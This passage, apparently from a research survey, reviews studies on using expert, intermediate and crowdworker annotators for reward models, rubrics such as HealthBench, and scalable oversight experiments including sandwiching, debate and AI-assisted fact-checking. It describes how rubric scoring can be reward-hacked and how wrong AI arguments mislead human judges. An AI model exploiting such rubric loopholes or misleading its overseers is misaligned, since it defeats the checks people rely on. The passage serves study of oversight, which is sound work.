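The most direct test would be to train one reward model on top experts' labels and another on intermediates' labels for the same pairs of answers, then see which scores new answers better. No published study seems to have done this, even for experts and crowdworkers.

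The data for a partial version already exist. MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, has four labels for each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from crowdworkers and two from "experts", meaning people with a graduate degree in the subject. Many of those experts would count as deliberate intermediates in this comparison. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in about 39 percent of the pairs.

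Researchers have used these data without separating the groups. *ResponseRank* picked one of the four labels at random for each pair. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of the 227 annotators was and gave less weight to the unreliable ones, which improved the trained models. It rated most annotators as reliable and a sizable minority as much less so. It would be useful to know how many of that minority had graduate degrees, because a method that estimates reliability from agreement can score an expert who disagrees with the other annotators as low as a careless worker.

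*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a different way to find good labels among ordinary users, by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while casual ones may choose at random. This identifies attentive users but may not identify the most knowledgeable among them, since an expert's labels are most valuable when the stronger model is wrong.

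Gooding and Mansoor's experiment comes closest to the missing test of annotator skill, though it sorted pairs of summaries by annotator agreement instead of sorting annotators by skill. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons. The first model used the pairs with the highest agreement, the second used those with the lowest, the third used pairs with a range of agreement levels, and the fourth used a random selection. The model trained on the range was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

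The models also differed in which qualities they judged well. Scores from the high-agreement model tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency best, with a rank correlation of 0.75 on other summaries, against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. The model trained on the spread was better on relevance, with 0.74 against 0.51. Training on obvious pairs seems to help a reward model detect plain errors, while training on contested pairs seems to help it judge choices such as what to include. Developers who keep only unanimous labels may therefore lose much of what skilled annotators can add.

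The missing experiment would need carefully chosen test labels. If experts label the test pairs, the reward model trained on expert labels has an advantage that may come from shared taste. Questions with known answers would avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people ask chatbots.

### What an intermediate's label adds when a model can supply it

Language models now match trained annotators on many labeling tasks and cost far less. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* that leading models matched experts' labels in finance, law and biomedicine only about 64 to 69 percent of the time on average, but models have improved a great deal since then.

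Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, compared LLMs with annotators in training. Over a semester, 24 linguistics undergraduates learned to classify sentences from TED talks by whether they express a feeling, judge a person or assess a thing. A senior researcher labeled a sample of the same sentences. The models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all three categories. For feelings, the models' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.37 and 0.47, and the students' was 0.25.

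This conflicts with the idea that models resemble near-experts more than experts, but the comparison is uneven. The students' figure also includes their disagreements with each other, while each model was compared only with the senior researcher, whose labels had helped to choose the models' instructions. None of the students was a native speaker of English, and one senior researcher is a weak standard. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also relies on only one expert. It rates the expert's labels above those of students, crowdworkers and a model, but most of the students had little or no experience of annotation.

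No study in this section compares deliberate intermediates, as a separate group, with top experts on the same items and checks both against known answers. The study of political science PhD students comes closest, but it had no answer key.

A model can agree with intermediates as often as they agree with each other without reproducing their labels. Suppose a model and an intermediate are each right 75 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, and they agree on 65 percent of pairs. When they agree, they are right 88 percent of the time, so the human label adds a good deal of information, and the pairs on which they disagree can go to an expert. If they agreed on 95 percent of pairs, they would be right only 76 percent of the time when they agreed, and the human label would add almost nothing. Before replacing its intermediates, a developer should therefore check whether the model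 makes the same mistakes they do, which takes a few hundred items with trusted answers.

For ordinary items, the value of a bare label from an intermediate is probably falling. Gehrmann observes that in many cases only the highest-quality annotations can still improve reward models. On Nakamura and colleagues' easy texts, the models agreed with each other 98.6 percent of the time and with the PhD students 95.9 percent of the time, so paying for more student labels on such texts would add very little.

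Intermediates may still be the right people to represent a product's users. Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts for checking whether an automated judge predicts what a general researcher would think, and deep experts for checking detailed content. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several models disagree and using those cases to rewrite the instructions. An intermediate with some training in the field could do much of that work, because it requires noticing that a rule is unclear and explaining why.

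## Tests of written rationales, critiques and rubrics

Language models can now supply many ordinary labels, so a developer who still pays people may want written feedback from them more than labels. Someone who writes a paragraph about one pair of answers could have labeled several other pairs in the same time. Recent experiments have had mixed results on whether the written feedback is more useful than the extra labels.

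### Nine experts describe their standards

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' accounts of their own standards help a model reproduce their judgments. Three language-technology researchers and six IT professionals first scored business proposals, which AI systems had generated from patents, on six qualities such as technical validity and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they chose their scores, and explained their scores for a few sample proposals.

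The researchers then tried to make a small language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, give the same scores as each expert. They mainly used model editing, which changes a small part of a model so that it gives a particular response. They edited the model with a few of the expert's scored examples and varied what other information about the expert it received. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

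| What the model received | Average match across the nine experts |
|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 16.1% |
| Editing with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing with background, criteria and explained examples | 24.3% |
| Ordinary further training on the expert's scores | 33.3% |

Compared with editing that used only the expert's background, adding the criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, and adding both the criteria and the explained examples also lowered it for seven. With the criteria, the edited model still matched all nine experts better than the unedited model did.

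The falls may be due to model editing rather than to a gap between experts' stated rules and their verdicts like the one in the soybean experiment. Researchers developed model editing mainly to correct facts, and a paragraph about what makes a market attractive isn't much like a fact. Lin and colleagues did not try putting the criteria in the prompt, which most developers would do first. They also used only one small model and about 50 test proposals per expert, so some of the falls depended on only a few scores.

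Another problem is that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, and their standards may have changed in between. When the researchers had experts rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the percentages from this check are multiples of 12.5, so it may have covered as few as eight scores. But if the figure is roughly right, a model that matches an expert 29 percent of the time is not far behind the expert's own consistency.

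Lin and colleagues had no group of intermediates, so even if the nine experts' criteria were poor, the study does not show that less experienced people would have written better ones. The researchers also did not check the experts' scores against how such businesses fare, so the nine count as experts by experience and standing.

### Reward models that learn from reasons

Larger experiments have tested whether written reasons improve a reward model. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 6,600 pairs of answers. One version learned to write an annotator's justification before naming the better answer, while another learned to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the first scored 88.1 percent and the second 90.0 percent. Models that gave each answer a numerical score did better than both,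 with a top result of 94.1 percent.

NVIDIA's researchers suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by copying people's explanations. Most of the loss from using explanations came from math and code, where they lowered the score from 90.9 to 84.9. But on the hardest chat questions, which most resembled the training data, explanations raised the score slightly, from 80.0 to 82.2.

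Using reasons from more than one person also helped. When the model learned from up to three justifications per pair instead of one, its score on the hard chat questions rose from 71.7 to 82.2. This may be because different annotators notice different things, though the model also had more text to learn from.

A model that copies justifications learns their filler along with their substance. More recent projects let the reward model write its own critique and check it against the human one, because a model choosing between two answers can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human annotator preferred the second set of ads because the first never named the product, used hashtags and went over the limit, but noted that the second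 left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but it praised the emoji and clear labels and made none of the annotator's four points. The larger o3 made three of them.

The best of the 19 models in that study recovered only about 40 percent of the annotators' reasons. The measure doesn't count good reasons that the annotators missed, so it probably understates how well the models reasoned. Still, a developer who trains only on verdicts would reward o3-mini for its emoji.

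Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gave a reward model extra reward when it chose the right answer and its critique also matched the main points of a human critique. Its average score on seven tests rose from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper reports the second average as 64.8, but this doesn't match its seven scores.) Only part of the data had human critiques, so a second model learned to estimate the extra reward for the rest.

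Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried the same method on two other models and found almost no benefit over verdicts alone. In their own method, a much stronger language model first turns the human critiques into lists of key points. From these lists, a helper model learns to write key points after seeing only the question and the two answers, so it can also do this for pairs that have no critique. A second helper checks whether the reward model's critique covers each point correctly (*m* points), omits it (*u*) or gets it wrong (*e*). The critique's score is

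$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose there are four key points about draft A, the answer that told the man on lisinopril he could safely take ibuprofen. A critique that covers two of them, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had omitted that last point instead of getting it wrong, it would have scored 0.67, because a mistake lowers the score more than an omission does.

The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

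| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts plus similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Verdicts plus key points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The second row is not a fair test of copying, because those models saw only the 12,000 pairs that had critiques, while the verdict-only models saw 60,000 pairs. The last row is more impressive, but part of its gain comes from letting the reward model use the key points to revise a failed attempt. The stronger model that wrote the original lists may also have added its own knowledge.

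In a further test, Li and colleagues kept the same 60,000 pairs and verdicts and varied only how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques. This is the best evidence that what the annotators wrote mattered, but the stronger model also had more critiques to process as the number rose, so the test doesn't separate its contribution from theirs.

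Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to extract yes-or-no judgments from human critiques. A remark that some code could use inline comments, for example, became "includes inline comments: no". A reward model trained on these judgments scored 83.6 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5 percent for a conventional model trained on preferences between the same answers. The conventional model scored higher on easy pairs (89.2 to 85.5) but lower on hard pairs (64.2 to 80.5), where the worse answer has the more polished style. Reasons seem to be most valuable where preferences alone would teach the model to reward polish.

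Some of that advantage came from telling the new model which quality to judge in each part of the test. When the researchers always told it to judge accuracy, it scored 81.9.

They also discarded more than 90 percent of the extracted judgments, keeping only those for which every other annotator had raised a similar point. This filter worked better in their tests than a looser or a stricter one. But like the filter for outlying labels in NVIDIA's preference data, it can discard points that only the most skilled annotator noticed, which are the main reason to pay a top expert for critiques.

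These later projects all drew on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. Wang and colleagues report that people with specialist knowledge of science, code or a language annotated 54 percent of its comparisons. Specialists and generalists worked on different questions, though, so the data do not show whose reasons were more useful.

### Comments on student papers and designs

A 2006 education study by Kwangsu Cho, Christian Schunn and Davida Charney compared critics more directly, using comments on papers in psychology courses. Students reviewed their classmates' papers, and an experienced psychology instructor also commented on the papers from one undergraduate course. The instructor wrote longer comments than the students and mostly told the writer what to change, while the undergraduates mixed such advice with praise. Undergraduates found both the advice and the praise helpful, and a writing expert also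 found the advice helpful.

This instructor had plenty to say, which fits the idea that experts who cannot state a general rule can still point out a fault. But this was only one expert, and a comment that people find helpful may not improve the paper. In a 2010 study of 28 undergraduates, Cho and Charles MacArthur found that students who had comments from several peers improved their papers more than students who had comments from one expert. Developers face a similar choice between one expert and several cheaper people. When several peers comment, the writer hears about a flaw even if only one of them notices it, as when the six programmers pooled their explanations.

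In 2009 Melissa Patchan, Charney and Schunn coded more than 1,400 comments by undergraduates, a writing instructor and a subject instructor for 29 features. The students' comments were fairly similar to the instructors'. The researchers advised training students to pay more attention to content and encouraging subject instructors to offer more solutions and explanations. The advice for subject instructors resembles the old complaint that experts explain too little, but it conflicts with the 2006 result, in which the subject expert gave a great deal of advice. Each study had only one subject instructor, so the difference may reflect two people's habits.

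Of these studies, a 2011 one by Patchan, Schunn and Russell Clark comes closest to testing deliberate intermediates. It compared reviews by peers and graduate teaching assistants in a natural science course, but included no top experts. The peers wrote longer comments and said more about the prose, and students revised more after reading peer comments. The final drafts differed only moderately in quality. Each student had several peer reviewers but only one assistant, and students also wrote better first drafts when they expected their peers to read them.

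A rubric can make up for some of a critic's missing skill. In 2016 Alvin Yuan and colleagues published "Almost an Expert", an experiment in which student designers received critiques of a visual design from experts and novices. Half of the critics in each group used a rubric based on expert knowledge. The students rated critiques from novices who used the rubric as just as valuable as the experts' critiques. They liked specific and positive critiques, and the rubric led critics to write more of both. Experts wrote longer critiques, and in an informal analysis they seemed to justify their points more clearly.

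Those ratings measure how valuable students found a critique, not whether the design got better. Students may have preferred a friendly comment to a harsh but correct one. The novices were also closer to crowdworkers than to trained intermediates, who might have needed the rubric less.

Critiques that AI systems write to help human judges raise different questions, because the judge then has to decide whether to believe them.

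### From a terse verdict to a rubric

Yuan's novices relied on expertise that someone had already written down. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) divided the work the same way on a large scale. 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each with a point value, for 5,000 conversations about health. A language model then checks answers against the criteria, so the physicians don't have to read every answer.

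An expert's short remark can be the starting point for such a rubric. Suppose a kidney specialist compares the two drafts about ibuprofen and says only, "B, but I'd worry if he's on a water pill." Water pills, or diuretics, are common blood-pressure drugs, and adding one to lisinopril and ibuprofen increases the risk of kidney injury. A pharmacy graduate could ask the specialist which sentence in draft A was worst and what draft B should have added, and then write this:

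| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm the kidneys | +4 | No | Yes |
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +2 | No | Yes |
| Asks about diuretics or warns that they add to the risk | +3 | No | No |
| Suggests paracetamol or another safer option | +1 | No | Yes |
| Says that the two drugs do not affect each other | −6 | Yes | No |

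HealthBench adds up the points, positive and negative, for every criterion an answer meets, then divides by the total positive points available. Draft A scores −6/10, or −60 percent, and draft B scores 7/10, or 70 percent. The label recorded only that B was better, but the rubric also shows what B still lacks.

The graduate should next look for bad answers that score well. A draft that gives every warning, mentions paracetamol, and then tells the man to take ibuprofen three times a day for a month would score 100 percent. The specialist would notice the ibuprofen advice at once and add a penalty for it. Without that penalty, the rubric would be open to reward hacking.

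The scoring formula can also create a loophole. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second way of scoring HealthBench, which gives credit for each fault that an answer avoids, and the scores were higher throughout. In the ibuprofen example, this method would give draft B 13/16, or 81 percent. An empty reply would get 6/16, or 38 percent, because it contains no false statement, while HealthBench's own formula would give it zero.

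In this example, the graduate supplied most of the wording for the specialist's judgment. The graduate's knowledge also mattered, because someone who did not know that water pills are diuretics might have left out the most useful part of the remark.

### What different authors put in their criteria

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluation criteria from subject experts and lay users in nutrition and math teaching with criteria from five language models. All of them wrote criteria for three tasks after seeing only the prompt, then revised them after seeing a model's answer.

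The experts focused on facts and on preventing misconceptions that could cause trouble later. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was clear and easy to use, while the language models mostly listed simple checks that it followed the prompt. Experts often wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, which suggests they could state at least some general standards in advance. After people and models had seen the answer, their criteria became more alike because they all drew on its content. People also added criteria in response to its errors and gaps, but the models did not.

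The study describes how the criteria differed but does not test which produced better scores, and the lay users were not deliberate intermediates. Its results suggest asking experts for criteria before they see any answers, then showing them a few answers so they can add any criteria they forgot.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models judged 1,147 pairs of answers using either human-written criteria or their own. For each pair, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. With model-written criteria, the better systems picked the right answer about 58 percent of the time. Human-written criteria raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

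The models were good at listing explicit instructions but often missed unstated ones. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead automatic judges, such as those in which the worse answer was much longer or sounded more professional, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. Someone without special expertise could also have written the criterion about rest breaks, so a large advantage for human rubrics does not by itself mean that a developer needs top experts to write them.

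Poor criteria can be worse than none. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that on one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose the best answer 57.0 percent of the time without a rubric, but only 50.6 percent when it first wrote its own.

A developer could also ask experts only for labels and have a model write the criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model compare preferred and rejected answers, propose criteria that might explain the choice, and keep only those that reproduce the label. This suits an expert who judges well but explains badly. However, a label does not show why the expert preferred an answer, so "is brief" could pass the check as easily as "warns about the kidneys". A deliberate intermediate could remove the irrelevant criteria or ask the expert about the doubtful ones.

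### Training on physicians' rubrics and on a model's

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of rubric authors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using either the physicians' rubrics or rubrics written by a language model, which could see a reference answer for some of them. The researchers then tested each trained model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

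| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

When the model had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, even though the physicians' should have had an advantage because physicians on the same project wrote the rubrics for the test. The 1.1-point gap is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. The 3.9-point loss without reference answers is larger, and suggests that expert knowledge still mattered but could come from an answer as well as from a list of criteria.

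This seems to conflict with *RubricBench*, where human criteria were far better. But the models there had no reference answers, and the pairs were unusually misleading. Together, the results suggest that a good answer from an expert may give a model enough to write a usable rubric. Experts who find it hard to state rules could then contribute by answering the question. However, copying expert answers directly gave the worst result in the table.

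Gunjal and colleagues also tried two ways of scoring with a rubric. One added up fixed weights for the criteria, and the other showed a judge model the whole rubric and asked for a single overall score. The second worked slightly better. As in Dawes's admissions research, experts may contribute more by naming the right criteria than by setting exact weights.

The table compares physicians with a language model, so it provides no direct evidence about intermediates. To test them, medical students could write rubrics for the same 3,500 prompts, and researchers could train another copy of the model on the students' rubrics. If that copy scored close to 34.8 percent, physicians' time would be better used to review the students' rubrics. No published study seems to have tried this.

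In a further test with medical answers, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judge models of every size better at recognizing the preferred answer, and that the smallest judges improved most. Like Yuan's novices, the smaller judges had an expert's list to work from.

A rubric does not make every weak judge reliable, however. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to compare expert human writing with a model's, and the weaker judge models could not tell the two apart. The tasks probably explain the difference. Almost any judge can check whether an answer mentions the kidneys, but checking whether a paragraph develops its argument well takes much of the skill that the rubric was supposed to replace.

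Developers face this problem in ordinary projects too. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building an educational chatbot. Teaching experts wrote the criteria, and a language model applied them so that the experts would not have to read every reply. The developers noticed that the model's scores were sometimes inconsistent, and looked for criteria that would distinguish versions of the chatbot. This is a sensible way to compare versions, but a criterion that every version fails would look useless by that standard, even if the experts considered it the most important.

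## Scalable oversight experiments with human judges

On the hardest tasks, no rubric exists for a weaker judge to use, and even the expert may be unsure of the answer. Scalable oversight gives the judge help from an AI that may be wrong. The judge can test the AI's argument step by step, or recognize a mistake from deep knowledge of the field. Someone who can do neither can still often judge correctly through calibrated deference, following the AI when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it isn't.

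### The expert as examiner

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such help with a method called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any method except asking experts or reading what experts have written. The experts join only at the end, to measure how well the non-experts did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with no clinical training trying to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice.

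In this design, the top expert serves as an examiner and never supervises the model day to day. This role suits someone who is accurate and expensive but explains little. Developers could use deliberate intermediates as supervisors, but researchers have mostly used crowdworkers.

### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

GPQA shows how large the gap can be between the two human groups used in sandwiching, experts and non-experts. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes they identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, compared with 25 percent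 expected from guessing, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

In GPQA, reasoning ability and a search engine were a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller on ordinary questions, since the question writers tried to write questions that outsiders would get wrong. Many of the "experts" were still students, who would count as deliberate intermediates in this comparison. GPQA therefore shows how much an intermediate's training helps, but not how much more a top expert would add.

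Models now do better than either group. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 percent. That score is for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the human figures of 65 and 34 percent that appear beside it come from the full set. A question entered Diamond only if both specialists who checked it were right and most outsiders were wrong, so the original human scores make a poor comparison. In 2024 OpenAI tested people with doctorates on the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70 percent.

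Vals AI no longer runs *GPQA Diamond* on new models, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. On questions like these, a single specialist can no longer serve as the expert who checks answers in a sandwiching experiment. Experimenters would need a panel of specialists or answers established in another way.

### A trial with exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment when models were much weaker. They hired careful workers with no special training and used answer keys in place of expert examiners. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words in five minutes, which was too little time to read it. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone.

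| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest method | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Participants reported that it helped to ask for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, and to put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word, a simpler explanation than the explicit reasoning these strategies may reflect. On the exam questions,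 participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong.

The message counts are weak evidence, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, just as chess players spend longer on difficult moves. But a rough calculation points the same way. Someone who guesses when stumped and gets 57.2 percent right on four-option questions knows about 43 percent of the answers. If that person takes the model's answer on the rest, and the model is right on 57.2 percent of those, the total is

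$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

which is almost exactly what the participants achieved. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 percent, below the actual 76.8. There the conversations probably did add something, since participants could ask for a quotation and then look it up in the text.

Deference led to good results here only because each side knew things the other did not. But when the weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

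Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best judge from each of the two groups of five. These judges scored 84 and 89 percent without help, better than the model, so including them would have violated the premise of the experiment. The choice was reasonable, but it removed the participants who could have shown whether a capable judge gains anything from the model.

### Consulting a model that is usually right

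Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that their participants were unlikely to know. In the first, 192 crowdworkers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand.

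People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After the conversation they were right 71 percent of the time, significantly less than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all of the model's original answers. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but these figures imply that they also rejected about 100 of its correct answers.

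In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so explicit questioning sometimes worked without subject knowledge. General reasoning ability helped only a little. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test and at 0.15 with scores on a syllogism test.

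Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, though in an unplanned analysis they were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. The other half deferred to the model more, which made their stated probabilities better calibrated because the model was right three times in four.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom had more time and could use outside sources. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer, again right 75 percent of the time, and its argument, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73 percent of the time and the group without it 74 percent. Subject experts judged that only about 40 percent of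 the suggested questions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits existing beliefs. A judge who confirms one true statement in an argument may wrongly take it as support for the conclusion. But the online evidence on questions that mislead GPT-4 may also be misleading, which would have drawn people toward the wrong answer even if they had never seen the AI's.

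Ten more people did the research with no AI help, and they also averaged 73 percent. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, while two others got only 24 and 28. Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the pattern would fit if seeing an AI's answer moves everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's, which helps weak judges and holds back strong ones. A developer with good judges might therefore have them answer before they see the model's answer.

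Most of the freelancers had degrees but no professional background in these subjects. Experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict their accuracy. This is weak evidence against intermediates, because only a few people had such experience and the analysis measured its effect across all the questions, including those on subjects like Lojban, where it was unlikely to help.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

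The judges in these experiments had to decide for themselves when to defer, whereas Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had software make that decision. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

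The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking skill were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people make somewhat different mistakes. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may overstate it.

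They then tested nine kinds of AI help on these low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of crowdworkers. The table shows how often individuals were right. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
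| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the search results with quotations gave a statistically significant improvement. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right but misled them badly when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Judges without deep knowledge did better with evidence they could reason from than with the AI's own argument.

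The benefit disappeared when the researchers went back to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without help, these workers were right on 74.1 percent of the low-confidence sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. Practice had apparently helped these workers as much as the best kind of assistance. It probably also explains part of the study's top result, 91.3 percent overall with quotations and majority votes, because many people in that round had taken part before. In the later round, sending low-confidence sentences to practiced people without help gave 90.3 percent overall.

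This is useful evidence for training crowdworkers to be closer to intermediates, though the study does not separate what individuals learned from changes in who took part. The verdicts counted as correct came from examiners with special training in fact-checking, who decided by majority vote of three. These examiners were closer to deliberate intermediates than to top experts, and when the researchers reviewed a sample of their verdicts, they found them very accurate.

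### Judging a debate

Researchers hope that when two people or models debate a question, the judge will recognize a mistake that an opponent points out, even if the judge could not have found it alone. Explicit reasoning should matter most here because the judge's whole task is to compare arguments.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations. Judges, many of them student debaters, were right 84 percent of the time. In "consultancy", where a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right 74 percent of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they answered without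 the story or any arguments.

The "experts" in these debates knew more than the judges only because they had the text. A judge could have caught up by reading for half an hour, but quotations can't replace years of training in pharmacology. Judges could also trust that the quotations were genuine. In a debate about whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, the two sides might cite different trials, and someone without medical training may have no way to tell which trial matters.

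Even with stories, debate has not always helped. In two experiments from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make human judges more accurate under time pressure. In one version of their experiment, Jain and colleagues showed crowdworkers two opposing AI fact-checks side by side. The crowdworkers were right 64.9 percent of the time, no better than without help. This was not a fair test of debate at its best, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides and people had twice as much text to read as in any other version.

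The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it might in practice, because the adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time. A judge who always followed that adviser would be right 50 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for following a model that is right that often. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by consulting a leading model that argued for its own best answer.

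Experiments that vary the judge's skill have mostly used models as judges. Recchia and colleagues describe one by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in which more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. They point out that the better judges may have won more often because they knew more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard. The same doubt would apply to a comparison of top experts with intermediates. A researcher who wanted to find out which group judges arguments better would need questions that neither group could answer without the debate.

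### Code review and convincing mistakes

Code review tests whether people can use an AI's critique. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs. They had contractors insert bugs into code and describe them, which gave the model known mistakes to learn from. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human code reviewers 63 percent of the time. It also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

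Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case where adding people could not improve on the AI's own performance. That is true of the number of bugs caught, but removing false reports is valuable when somebody has to act on every critique. Removing them also takes knowledge of programming, though perhaps not top expertise, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. The contractors were experienced enough to review code for pay, which places many of them near the deliberate intermediates, but the study did not compare skill levels.

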